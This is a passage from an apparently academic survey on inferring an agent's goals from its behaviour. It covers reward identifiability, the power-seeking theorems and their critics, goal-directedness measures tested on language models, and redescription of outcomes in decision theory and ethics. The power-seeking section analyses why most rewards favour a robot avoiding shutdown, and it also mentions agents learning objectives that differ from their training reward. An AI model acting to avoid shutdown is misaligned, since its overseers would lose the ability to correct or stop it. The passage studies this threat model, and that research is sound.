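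A smaller change in the odds can lead to the same errors, but only if the two rewards are more extreme. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that after any change in the transitions, rewards that an observer could not tell apart before can differ as much as the paper's distance measure allows.

Changing the discount factor has a similar effect, because shaping that cancels at one discount factor leaves a remainder at another. Suppose we shape the can reward at a discount factor of 0.9, with a potential of −1,000 for a high battery and 0 for a low one. If the robot then uses 0.91, the remainder is a bonus of 10 points for every step that ends with a high battery, so the robot should now wait when its battery is high instead of searching for cans.

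These results show what could happen if we know nothing about the size or form of the reward. If every reward in the battery example is between −10 and 10, the average for a search with the better battery must be between −2.4 and 1.4. As Skalse and colleagues note, the result for changed transitions also relies on rewards that depend on the next state. It therefore does not contradict the guarantee for state-only rewards.

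### Goals and habits in animals

Psychologists use a related test, reward devaluation, to distinguish goals from habits. They make a rewarding outcome less attractive and see whether the animal stops working for it. Abel and Ho give the example of moving the water in a maze. If a rat soon stops going to the old location, psychologists take this as evidence that it was pursuing the water and not just repeating a route.

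In a classic version from 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, they gave the rats pellets and made them ill afterward. When the rats could press the lever again, they pressed it less. No pellets came during this test, so the rats couldn't have learned from it that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets. Adams later found that rats with much more training kept pressing, as if the action had become a habit.

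A reward for eating good pellets predicts that the rats will press the lever less, and a reward for pressing predicts that they will continue. If they press less, we could still save the second explanation by adding that pressing earns nothing once the pellets have caused illness. A reward on histories can always include such an exception, so the test is informative only if we specify the reward before we see the result.

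The animal or robot also has to know about the change, because a false belief can look like a different goal. This happened with the delivery drone and its faulty map. If we first show our robot the charger's new location and it still goes left, ignorance is a less likely explanation.

### What most state rewards favor

We may know that an agent maximizes some reward on states without knowing which one. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many environments, most such rewards favor keeping options open.

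Suppose a robot can shut down permanently or keep running and later settle in one of three rooms. It maximizes its long-run average reward, so only its final state matters. We can assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the shutdown state and the three rooms in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them, so the robot should keep running in the other 18, or three quarters. Turner and colleagues proved that in a similar environment, at least half of the ways to rearrange any reward among the states favor avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this lower bound to three quarters.

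The power of a state is how well an optimal agent can do from there, averaged over many possible rewards. It excludes the reward for the current state and is expressed as an amount per step. If the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1, a permanent shutdown state has a power of 1/2. A state where the robot can stay or move to one other permanent state has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average.

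The theorem requires a symmetry in the environment. Once we relabel the states, anything the robot could do after closing its options must also be possible after keeping them open. The robot must also care about the future. With a discount factor of 0, it compares only the two possible next states, and if their rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the higher reward.

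"Most rewards" here means most of the ways of rearranging a reward among states, so it does not imply that a particular robot will probably avoid shutdown. For example, if the robot's designers give it 1 point for being shut down and 0 otherwise, shutting down is optimal.

### Counting actions as part of the outcome

The tendency to keep options open also depends on which outcomes the rewards can score differently. Suppose a robot makes four button presses, choosing red or blue each time. If it presses red first, its screen goes dark permanently and the later presses have no effect. If it presses blue first, each of the next three presses turns the screen the color of the button pressed. We give every possible outcome a different score and consider all the ways to rearrange the scores.

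| What the score depends on | Outcomes after going dark | Outcomes after staying on | Share of arrangements that favor staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final screen | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Everything the screen showed | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| Everything the screen showed and every press | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |

A state-only reward is like the first row if the final screen lasts forever and the robot maximizes its long-run average reward. With ten later presses instead of three, the first row stays at 2/3, the second rises to 1,024/1,025, and the third stays at 1/2.

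In the third row, we can match the eight records that begin with red to the eight that begin with blue. Swapping the scores within each pair turns any arrangement that favors staying on into one that favors going dark, so there are equally many arrangements of each kind. The twitch reward belongs in this row too. If we chose the scores at random, the best sequence of presses would look as arbitrary as twitching.

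State augmentation can therefore remove the tendency even though the rewards still depend only on the state. If the state records every press, a reward on the final state can give each complete history its own score, as in the third row. Whether most state-only rewards favor staying on therefore depends on what the states record.

The split is even only if the robot keeps pressing buttons after its screen goes dark. If shutting down makes further actions impossible, only one complete record includes a shutdown, and eight still do not. The share that favors staying on is then 8/9 again, even though the scores depend on actions.

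### Whether trained objectives are like random ones

One objection is that designers do not choose rewards at random. They train agents for particular purposes, and can include a preference for accepting shutdown. Thorstad argues that anyone making the case for catastrophic risk must show not only that power would help with many goals, but also that AI agents would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. For example, money is useful for many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the law matter too.

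Thorstad also doubts that errors like the one with keys and chests will persist in systems with much broader training. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it answered no and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model understands what people want. But the model was only describing what it would do, and a test like the moved charger would require observing what it does when the harmful option is available and useful.

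Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends using random goals to represent our ignorance of an agent's aims. Without information about those aims, we have no reason to expect one outcome to have a higher utility than another, so we should consider every rearrangement of the utilities equally likely. On this view, random goals provide an initial prediction, which evidence about how an agent was trained can change.

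However, this starting point depends on how we divide up the outcomes. In the table, treating all arrangements as equally likely gives a probability of 2/3, 8/9 or 1/2 that the robot should stay on, depending on whether outcomes include earlier screens and button presses. Not knowing the robot's goals gives us no reason to choose one description over another.

One could reply that designers usually care about results, such as a delivered parcel or a working program, and not about arbitrary sequences of actions. This makes the first two rows more relevant than the third. But the reply relies on information about how people choose objectives, which may also favor rewards for obeying instructions or asking permission. The trained agent may also learn an objective that differs from its training reward, as the agent that collected keys did.

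Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but concludes that the claim may have limited value for prediction. Often neither of two options gives an agent more power in every relevant sense, so we need to know the agent's goals to predict its choice. The claim is more useful for prediction when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

In the extreme case, one option lets the agent bring about everything the other does, and more. Suppose the robot with the screen could stay on now and still choose a permanently dark screen later. If only the final screen matters, staying on is at least as good under every possible score, so we don't need to assume anything about how likely each score is. But if the robot earns a point for pressing red first, it should press red, no matter how many options it loses.

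## Measuring how well a goal explains behavior

A goal can be much shorter than the behavior it explains. Suppose a robot moves on a grid of 100 cells and can go in four directions from each cell. An arbitrary policy is a list of 100 directions at 2 bits each, or 200 bits. The compliance reward, which rewards the robot for following a given policy, has to contain the same list, so it is about as long. The goal "reach the exit" only has to specify which of the 100 cells is the exit, which takes 7 bits.

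*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines the description length of a policy as the smallest number of bits that can encode it, given a fixed family of codes. The grid has 2²⁰⁰ policies but only 100 possible exits. If we fix a rule for choosing between equally short routes, at most 100 policies take the best route to some exit, so a randomly chosen policy has less than a 1 in 10⁵⁸ chance of being one of them. If "reach the exit" predicts the robot's move in every cell, the match is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence. A matching compliance reward doesn't provide this kind of evidence, because every policy has one.

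We should also count the program that finds the routes. It might take several hundred bits, which is more than the list for one maze, but the same program works for any number of mazes. For ten mazes of 100 cells each, the list and the compliance reward each take 2,000 bits, while "go to the marked exit" stays the same length. The program can also use that goal to find a route in an eleventh maze, for which the list has no entries.

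Some policies also have short descriptions. "Always go left" takes only 2 bits, so its compliance reward is short too. We therefore need to compare the combined length of the goal and a planning method with the length of the most direct description of the policy.

### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this comparison into a probability. A device description specifies how a system responds to inputs, and an agent description specifies what it optimizes. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". A neural network that plays Go is easier to describe as an agent, because its goal is just to win at Go, while its device description is a huge list of numbers.

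The calculation has three steps.

1. For each possible device, find the probability that it would produce the observed actions. Average these probabilities, giving simpler devices more weight. One option is a weight of 2^(−ℓ) for a device that takes ℓ bits to describe. Call the result D.
2. For each possible goal, work out the best actions, and assume that an agent takes one of them most of the time and otherwise makes a mistake. Average the probabilities of the observed actions over the goals in the same way. Call the result G.
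3. If agents and devices are equally likely at first, the probability that the system is an agent is G/(G + D).

In the experiments, a marker moves on a grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device chooses each move based on its previous move and the type of cell in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion fixed rules. An agent's goal is one of the balloons. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of D and of G, so a lower number means a better explanation.

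| Behavior | Devices | Agents | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

In the second row, the difference of 6.85 means the observed moves are about 940 times as probable under the agent explanation. The last row is less informative. It gives a 92% probability that the random mover is a device, but guessing each move at random would score 100 × log 4 = 138.6, which is better than either explanation. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so one can be high even when both explanations are poor.

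Compliance rewards cause a problem here too. Orseau and colleagues consider a version that penalizes devices for the computation they need but does not penalize agents for planning. If every device also has a compliance reward, everything may look like an agent. To prevent this, they count the length of a goal twice. On the 100-cell grid, the compliance reward then counts as 400 bits, compared with 200 for the list of moves (before any penalty for computation), but "reach the exit" counts as only 14.

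### Comparing a goal with chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal's predictions with random guessing instead. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a given goal, it is the largest value, over all β, of the average of

Σ [log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)],

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions, a is the action taken in situation s, and n is the number of actions available. The policy π_β is the most random one that achieves a given expected utility, which keeps other assumptions to a minimum. For a single decision, it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). If β is 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it settles on the best action.

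Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes toward it 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if not. The best prediction comes from β = log 2, which makes π_β go toward the cheese 80% of the time, as the mouse does. The average log probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for guessing at random, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, or 1 bit, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from it has the same MEG, because β can be negative.

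If the goal can be any reward on states and actions, every policy that doesn't randomize gets the maximum score. The compliance reward makes the policy the only optimal one, so as β grows, π_β predicts every action with near certainty. For 100 moves in four directions, the score is 100 × log 4 = 138.6 nats, or 200 bits. The twitching robot also gets a perfect score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest considering only goals about other variables, such as the states. They note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward its own text would not be very informative for the same reason.

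Leaving out the actions helps only if the states don't record them. The robot in the earlier example goes to room X from A and to room Y from B. Any reward on rooms makes X equally attractive from both starting rooms, so π_β goes to X with the same probability from each. The best prediction under this constraint gives each room a 50% chance, which is no better than guessing, so the robot's MEG is 0. If the state also records the previous room and action, the MEG rises to the maximum of 0.69, even though the robot's behavior hasn't changed.

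However, the score of 0 doesn't prove the robot has no goal. The starting room might indicate which of two customers is waiting for a parcel. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the goal of an agent that follows instructions must be allowed to depend on the instruction.

Another remedy they mention is to penalize complex goals. Suppose our robot visits each of the 100 cells once. The compliance reward saves 200 bits compared with guessing the moves, but takes 200 bits to write, so it gains nothing. After ten visits to each cell, it saves 2,000 bits, for a net gain of 1,800. But it still does no better than the list of moves it copies, so a goal has to beat the direct description as well as chance, as in the comparison of agents and devices.

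MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge and wind that sometimes blows the agent toward it. They calculated the score for the true reward, and trained a small neural network to assign rewards to cells in a way that predicted the policy well. The score for this fitted reward fell from 26.1 when 10% of the policy's moves were random to 0.09 when 90% were. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal area.

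| Size of the goal area | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

More policies reach a larger goal area, so reaching it is weaker evidence of a goal. But the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts its route better than a reward for the whole area. So the reward that best explains a policy may not be the one the researchers used to compute the policy. In the first row, the true reward also scores higher than the fitted one, which shows that the search can miss a better explanation.

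### Tests on language models

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the goal of reaching a marked square on a grid explains the moves of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and from open floors to mazes. There were ten grids of each type, and the model was run ten times on each grid.

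The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in mazes. Only one move from each cell is optimal in these mazes, so if the model's mistakes were spread evenly over the other three, knowing the goal would save about 0.55 of a possible 2 bits per move compared with guessing. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference, which counts against explanations such as a habit of going right.

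Some of the mistakes fit a second goal. When the researchers added a key but no door for it to open, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in about two thirds of runs. "Reach the marked square, with some preference for keys" takes only a few more bits to describe than the original goal and predicts more of the moves.

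A model can also make mistakes because it misrepresents the grid. Arghal and colleagues trained a classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches must be due to chance, because there are only four directions. Averaged over the five grid sizes, about 87% of all moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the reconstructed one. When the researchers replaced activations, the model's moves changed only if the replacement covered all layers at once. It is therefore unclear whether the model relies on the information the classifier found.

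Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate a lack of ability from a lack of effort. Their measure is

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance).

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, using measurements with random errors. The researchers first test how accurately it can measure a single block, then simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured every block that well. Suppose random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the simulated towers 17 cm and the actual towers 16.5 cm. The actual towers are 1.5 cm taller than random pairs and the simulated towers are 2 cm taller, so the score is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

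They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per setting. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks, especially those that required gathering information. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities would allow. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the models, not just the tasks.

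The score covers only the goal in the prompt. If training has also rewarded a model for finishing quickly, the model may skip measurements to save time. It could then get a low score even though it is balancing the two goals well.

### When the planner is unknown

All these methods assume something about how an agent turns its goal into actions, for example that it usually chooses the best action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what we can infer without such an assumption. They describe an agent as a pair: a reward and a planner, where a planner is any rule that turns rewards into policies. For a robot that always takes the best route to the exit, at least four such pairs produce the same policy.

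| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finds the policy with the highest return | Points for reaching the exit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Compliance reward |
| Ignores the reward and always produces this policy | 0 everywhere |
| Finds the policy with the lowest return | Minus the points for reaching the exit |

We might hope to choose the first pair because it is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair:

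1. Given any of these pairs, we can calculate the policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes only a short extra program. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
2. Given the policy, another short program can construct the second or third pair. So these pairs can't be much longer than the shortest program for the policy.
3. The second and third pairs are therefore among the simplest, up to a small constant.

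This is consistent with the 200-bit count, which assumed that we write the policy as a list. The shortest program for this robot's policy might be "take the best route to cell 57". A program for the compliance reward can include the same instruction and give 1 point for every move that agrees with it, so it is short too. Description length can separate the goal from the compliance reward only if our encoding prevents a reward from containing a planner.

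The fourth pair has the opposite reward, but it is about as short as the first and predicts the same moves in every maze. Watching the robot in more environments therefore can't rule it out, unless we assume, as Amin and Singh did, that the agent acts optimally.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the pairs we would find reasonable for people are longer than these degenerate ones, because they have to specify people's biases in detail. In one study they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the strength of this effect for each product and each person.

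Lengths also depend on the language we write the programs in. For any pair, we could invent a language that describes it in one bit. An object's lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object, but this constant can be arbitrarily large. A constant of 200 bits can reverse any comparison on our 100-cell grid.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need further assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. One modest assumption is that an agent does better than chance at what it is trying to do. This rules out the fourth pair. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version of MEG that gives a negative score to an agent that does worse than chance. For some machines, we don't have to assume a planner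 at all. With a traditional chess program, for example, we can see how it searches for good moves by reading its code.

### Whether goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system, and it depends on the model's assumptions.

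MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese there as any other, so a mouse that wants cheese gets the same MEG score as one that doesn't. They can accept this because they treat MEG as evidence about goals and state that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals. We can get more evidence by putting cheese in the grid.

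A harder problem is how precisely to specify the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Replacing the cheese with another piece, or with other food, would help distinguish some of these goals, but we can always divide the goal more finely. MEG alone can't identify the right one. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a final outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent's MEG score for the intermediate state is at least as high as its score for the outcome. A high score for reaching the cheese is therefore compatible with wanting to eat it or just wanting to be there.

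Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, so we can't predict either one separately. The computation required also grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical difficulty, but it doesn't show that the mice have no definite goals.

Orseau and colleagues accept that whether something counts as an agent or a device depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. In one of their runs, the marker seems to change its target partway. An observer who considers only agents with a fixed goal would call it a device, because the agent explanation scores 92.14 and the device explanation 64.49 (lower is better). An observer who also considers agents that can switch goals would call it an agent, because the agent explanation then scores 30.30. We can still compare the two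 observers, since the second one's hypotheses made the same moves far more probable.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, ask when a group of agents acts as a single agent. They note that anything can count as an agent if we allow any utility function. A constant utility function is enough, because it never leads to a false prediction, though it never leads to an informative one either.

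Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy changes in response to at least one change in the rest of the system, and they require a single utility function to fit its responses to all such changes. A robot that reverses its commands after someone rewires its motors can qualify, but one that always sends the command "left" cannot. But even an agent that changes its policy for no reason meets both conditions, because a constant utility function fits any response. To exclude such agents, we would also have to require the utility function to rule out some policies.

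## Redescribing outcomes in decision theory and ethics

Any behavior maximizes a constant utility function, but the axioms of expected-utility theory seem to rule out preferences that run in a circle, because these violate transitivity. Yet we can remove the circle by describing the outcomes in more detail. Moral philosophers use a similar method to turn a rule about actions, such as "do not break promises", into a ranking of outcomes.

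### Three trades for three cents

Suppose an agent prefers a cherry to an apple, a banana to a cherry and an apple to a banana, and would pay at least a penny for each improvement. It starts with an apple. It pays a penny to trade it for a cherry, another to trade the cherry for a banana, and a third to trade the banana for an apple. It now has an apple again, but three cents less.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses trades like these to argue that circular preferences are irrational. In Gustafsson's retelling of a 1955 example, a dean has three job contracts, with lower salaries for higher ranks. The dean charges a new professor $20 for each swap, until the professor has paid $60 to get back the original offer.

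An agent that knows which offers are coming can avoid the loss. It knows that once it has the banana it will pay to swap it for the apple, so accepting the banana would leave it with an apple and three cents poorer. It prefers having the cherry for one cent, so it stops there. Gustafsson accepts this objection to the simple version and constructs other series of offers that also exploit agents with foresight.

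Describing the outcomes more finely removes the loss even if the agent has no foresight. The agent had made no trades when it held the first apple and two when it bought the last one. If "an apple at the start" and "an apple after two trades" are different outcomes, the agent can value them differently.

| Outcome | Value in cents | Paid so far | Value minus payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
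| Cherry | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Banana | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Apple after two trades | 6 | 3 | 3 |

These preferences are transitive, and by its own standards the agent ends up three cents better off. It is like Grace's traveler, who paid to fly to Paris and back and got what they paid for. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about, so the two apples are different outcomes if the agent cares how it got them.

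If the agent goes around the circle again, the second cherry has to be worth more than the second apple, and so on. After 100 rounds it has paid $3. We then need a list of 301 outcomes, each worth more than the one before, and the axioms allow such a list.

### The charge of emptiness

Some circular preferences seem to require a more detailed description of the outcomes. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would rather stay home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay home, because turning down the mountains to stay home would be cowardly.

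Maurice's reasons make sense, and they suggest that staying home is really two outcomes, because it makes him a coward if he turned down the mountains but not if he turned down Rome. He then ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as home without cowardice, Rome, the mountains, and home with cowardice.

But the same repair can remove any cycle of preferences, even an irrational one. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who wants only a high return but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. If we split Fiat shares into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", the cycle disappears, but Herb's choices still make no sense for somebody who only wants a high return. So if we may describe outcomes however we like, transitivity doesn't rule out any pattern of choices.

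This worry dates back to the first counterexamples to expected utility. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) quotes Amos Tversky's 1975 warning that without limits on interpretation, decision theory becomes empty both as a description of choices and as a standard for them.

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome uses the problem against a view named after David Hume. He describes a Humean as someone who believes that no preference is irrational on its own, and a moderate Humean as one who adds that some combinations of preferences are. Transitivity is the standard example of such a restriction. If outcomes can be redescribed so that no choices violate transitivity, a moderate Humean ends up allowing any pattern of choices.

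### Broome's limit and Dreier's question

Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only when it is rational to prefer one to the other. Equivalently, we could leave the descriptions alone and require people to be indifferent between outcomes that differ in no important way. Maurice may count staying home as two different outcomes, because cowardice makes it worse. Herb may not distinguish outcomes by the name of the car company he rejected, because it does not affect his return. The fruit trader may count two apples as different only if having made two trades is a rational ground for wanting the apple more.

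This restores the force of transitivity, but only by declaring some preferences irrational in themselves, which a Humean cannot do. It also requires us to know which differences matter. Filipović changes Maurice's story so that he would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after turning down a trip to see them. It is hard to decide whether feeling silly makes staying home a worse outcome without first deciding whether Maurice is right to care about the option he rejected, which is the question the principle was supposed to settle.

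James Dreier, who is more sympathetic to Humeans, looks instead at what the agent actually cares about. In *Rational preference* (1996), he argues that we should ask Maurice whether he cares that mountaineering was the alternative to staying home (the central passage is quoted in Mamou 2018, *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*). If he does, his preferences are consistent. If he never noticed that his preferences formed a circle, or noticed but didn't care about the difference, they are irrational, even though somebody else could have had a good reason for the same choices.

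The same question applies to the fruit trader. If the trader enjoys trading, it has paid three cents for entertainment. If it sees no difference between the two apples, it has lost three cents, and the table of values does not describe what it values.

Dreier also suggests testing whether Maurice would prefer "home when the alternative is Rome" to mountaineering. Nobody could face this choice, because the alternative to home would then be mountaineering, not Rome, but Maurice can imagine it. Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who has the same circular preferences for a different reason. She likes Rome but would be homesick there if she knew she could have stayed home. In her case, Rome is the outcome to split, so she can fail a test about staying home and still be reasonable.

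This shows that the test has to cover every option that might need splitting, which can require many imaginary choices. It is less of a problem for the original question, since Mauricette can easily explain what she cares about. Baccelli and Mongin raise the more serious difficulty that people facing complicated gambles may be unable to say how they distinguish the outcomes. They still consider the agent's actual preferences a better guide than Broome's principle.

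Filipović rejects both solutions and proposes that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that rationality does not require transitivity in every area of life. Transitivity then still constrains preferences wherever it applies, but we need an account of where that is.

### Choices that depend on the menu

Amartya Sen's examples from 1993 challenge the contraction condition, which is even more basic than transitivity. It requires that an option chosen from a menu still be chosen when other options are removed. Suppose a guest choosing first from a plate of cake takes the medium slice when there is a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice when there is only a small and a medium one. This violates the condition because the medium slice is still available.

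The guest never takes the largest slice, out of politeness. One way to include this politeness in the options is to describe each one by what everybody gets, such as "the medium slice for me, with the small and large ones left for the others". No option on the three-slice menu then appears on the two-slice menu, so the contraction condition holds trivially. Baccelli and Mongin object that this redescription protects the condition without explaining the choice.

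They make the same objection to calling the options "largest", "second-largest" and "smallest", but here it fails. The two-slice menu is now "largest" and "second-largest", which are both on the three-slice menu too, so the condition applies. The guest satisfies it by taking the second-largest slice both times. Unlike the first description, this one also predicts which slice the guest will take from a plate of seven.

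In Sen's other example, somebody accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The person declines because the larger menu changes what they believe about the acquaintance, and so how they see the visit, not out of politeness. If that explanation is right, the person should also decline an invitation to tea alone after hearing about the cocaine from a neighbor. A redescription that only adds the menu to the name of the option gives no prediction for that case.

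Sen wanted to show that we cannot judge whether choices are rational from their formal pattern without also knowing what the person is trying to do. He did not intend to rescue the condition.

### Adding regret to a gamble

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais challenged the independence axiom with a pair of choices. We can picture each option as a draw from an urn of 100 numbered balls, with prizes in millions of francs.

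| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Within each choice, both options pay the same on balls 12 to 100, so those balls should make no difference. On the other balls, each option pays the same in the second choice as in the first. An expected-utility maximizer who takes the safe option in the first choice must therefore take it in the second. Allais considered it reasonable to take the safe option first and the risky one second.

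A common defense of the axiom is that the two zeros on ball 11 are different outcomes. In the first choice, someone who gave up a certain 100 million and got nothing would feel regret. In the second, they would probably have got nothing anyway. For example, suppose prizes of 0, 100 and 500 million have utilities of 0, 100 and 120, and "0 with regret" has a utility of −200. In the first choice, the safe option has an expected utility of 100 and the risky one 12 − 2 + 89 = 99. In the second, the safe option has 11 and the risky one 12. Maximizing expected utility then means choosing the safe option first and the risky one second, as Allais recommended.

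Baccelli and Mongin point out that this account applies regret selectively. Someone who takes the safe option and draws one of the first ten balls has missed out on 500 million, and may regret that too. If this regret lowers the utility of 100 to 80, the safe option in the first choice is worth only 98 and the risky one is better. They also compare the defense with fully developed theories of regret and disappointment, and conclude that such a theory can keep the axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both.

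### From rules to rankings

In ethics, consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Utilitarianism, the best-known version, ranks outcomes by total well-being. Many people reject it because it can require terrible acts, such as killing one innocent person to make others happier. To consequentialize a rival theory is to rank outcomes so that the acts with the best available outcomes are exactly the acts that are right according to that theory.

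Dreier gave the basic method in 1993, which is to take whatever is important about an act according to the theory and count it as part of the outcome. If breaking promises is wrong, then the fact that a promise was broken is a bad feature of the outcome. The outcome must therefore include the act itself as well as its effects.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* shows that the recipe needs some adjustment. Suppose Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking his own. Most people think he should keep his promise. But if every broken promise is equally bad, the outcome in which he keeps it is worse, with two broken promises instead of one, so he should break it.

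The usual solution is to let the ranking depend on the agent. If Abe's own broken promises count ten times as much to him as other people's, breaking his promise has a badness of 10 and keeping it has a badness of 2. But under this ranking he should still break it to prevent eleven others from breaking theirs. An absolute ban requires strict priority or an infinite penalty, and S. Andrew Schroeder describes a ban on lying in these terms in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017). The ranking may also have to depend on the time. Otherwise Abe should break a promise today if this prevents him from breaking two tomorrow.

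### The equivalence thesis

According to the equivalence thesis, every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts in every possible world. Dreier and Douglas Portmore are among its best-known defenders. One general way to construct the counterpart is to rank the outcome of every act the original theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. This ranking is like a compliance reward, because we need all the original theory's verdicts before we can write it.

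Dreier and Portmore have different aims. Dreier takes the thesis to show that the distinction between consequentialist and other theories is unimportant. Portmore finds the idea that reasons for acting come from reasons for preferring outcomes compelling, and wants a theory that keeps it without the harsh verdicts of utilitarianism. Portmore's project can succeed even if a few theories have no exact consequentialist counterpart.

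The recipe also works in other directions. If we define showing proper respect for humanity as maximizing pleasure, then a theory that requires us always to show proper respect, as Kant's ethics does, gives the same verdicts as utilitarianism. So the fact that a theory has a consequentialist counterpart is not evidence for consequentialism in particular.

Many moral rules cover only cases where we know what each act will bring about. Seth Lazar constructs counterparts because decision theory could extend these rules to uncertain cases once we have a ranking of outcomes. But a ranking that matches our verdicts about cases with known outcomes doesn't settle the uncertain ones. Suppose a detour is worth 5 points to Abe but would make him break a promise. A penalty of 10 and a penalty of 100 both forbid the detour, so that verdict doesn't determine which penalty is correct. If the detour has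 only a 10% chance of making him break the promise, the expected penalties are 1 and 10, so the smaller penalty permits the detour and the larger one still forbids it.

### Brown's limits

The equivalence thesis is much harder to defend if the ranking can't change. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, and that an act is right if and only if the world it leads to ranks at least as high as every available alternative. The same ranking applies to every agent and every set of options, which also rules out one that changes over time. Brown proves that a theory fits this definition exactly when it meets three conditions:

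- Agent neutrality: if two people face the same set of possible worlds, the same choices are right for both.
- No moral dilemmas: every choice includes at least one right option.
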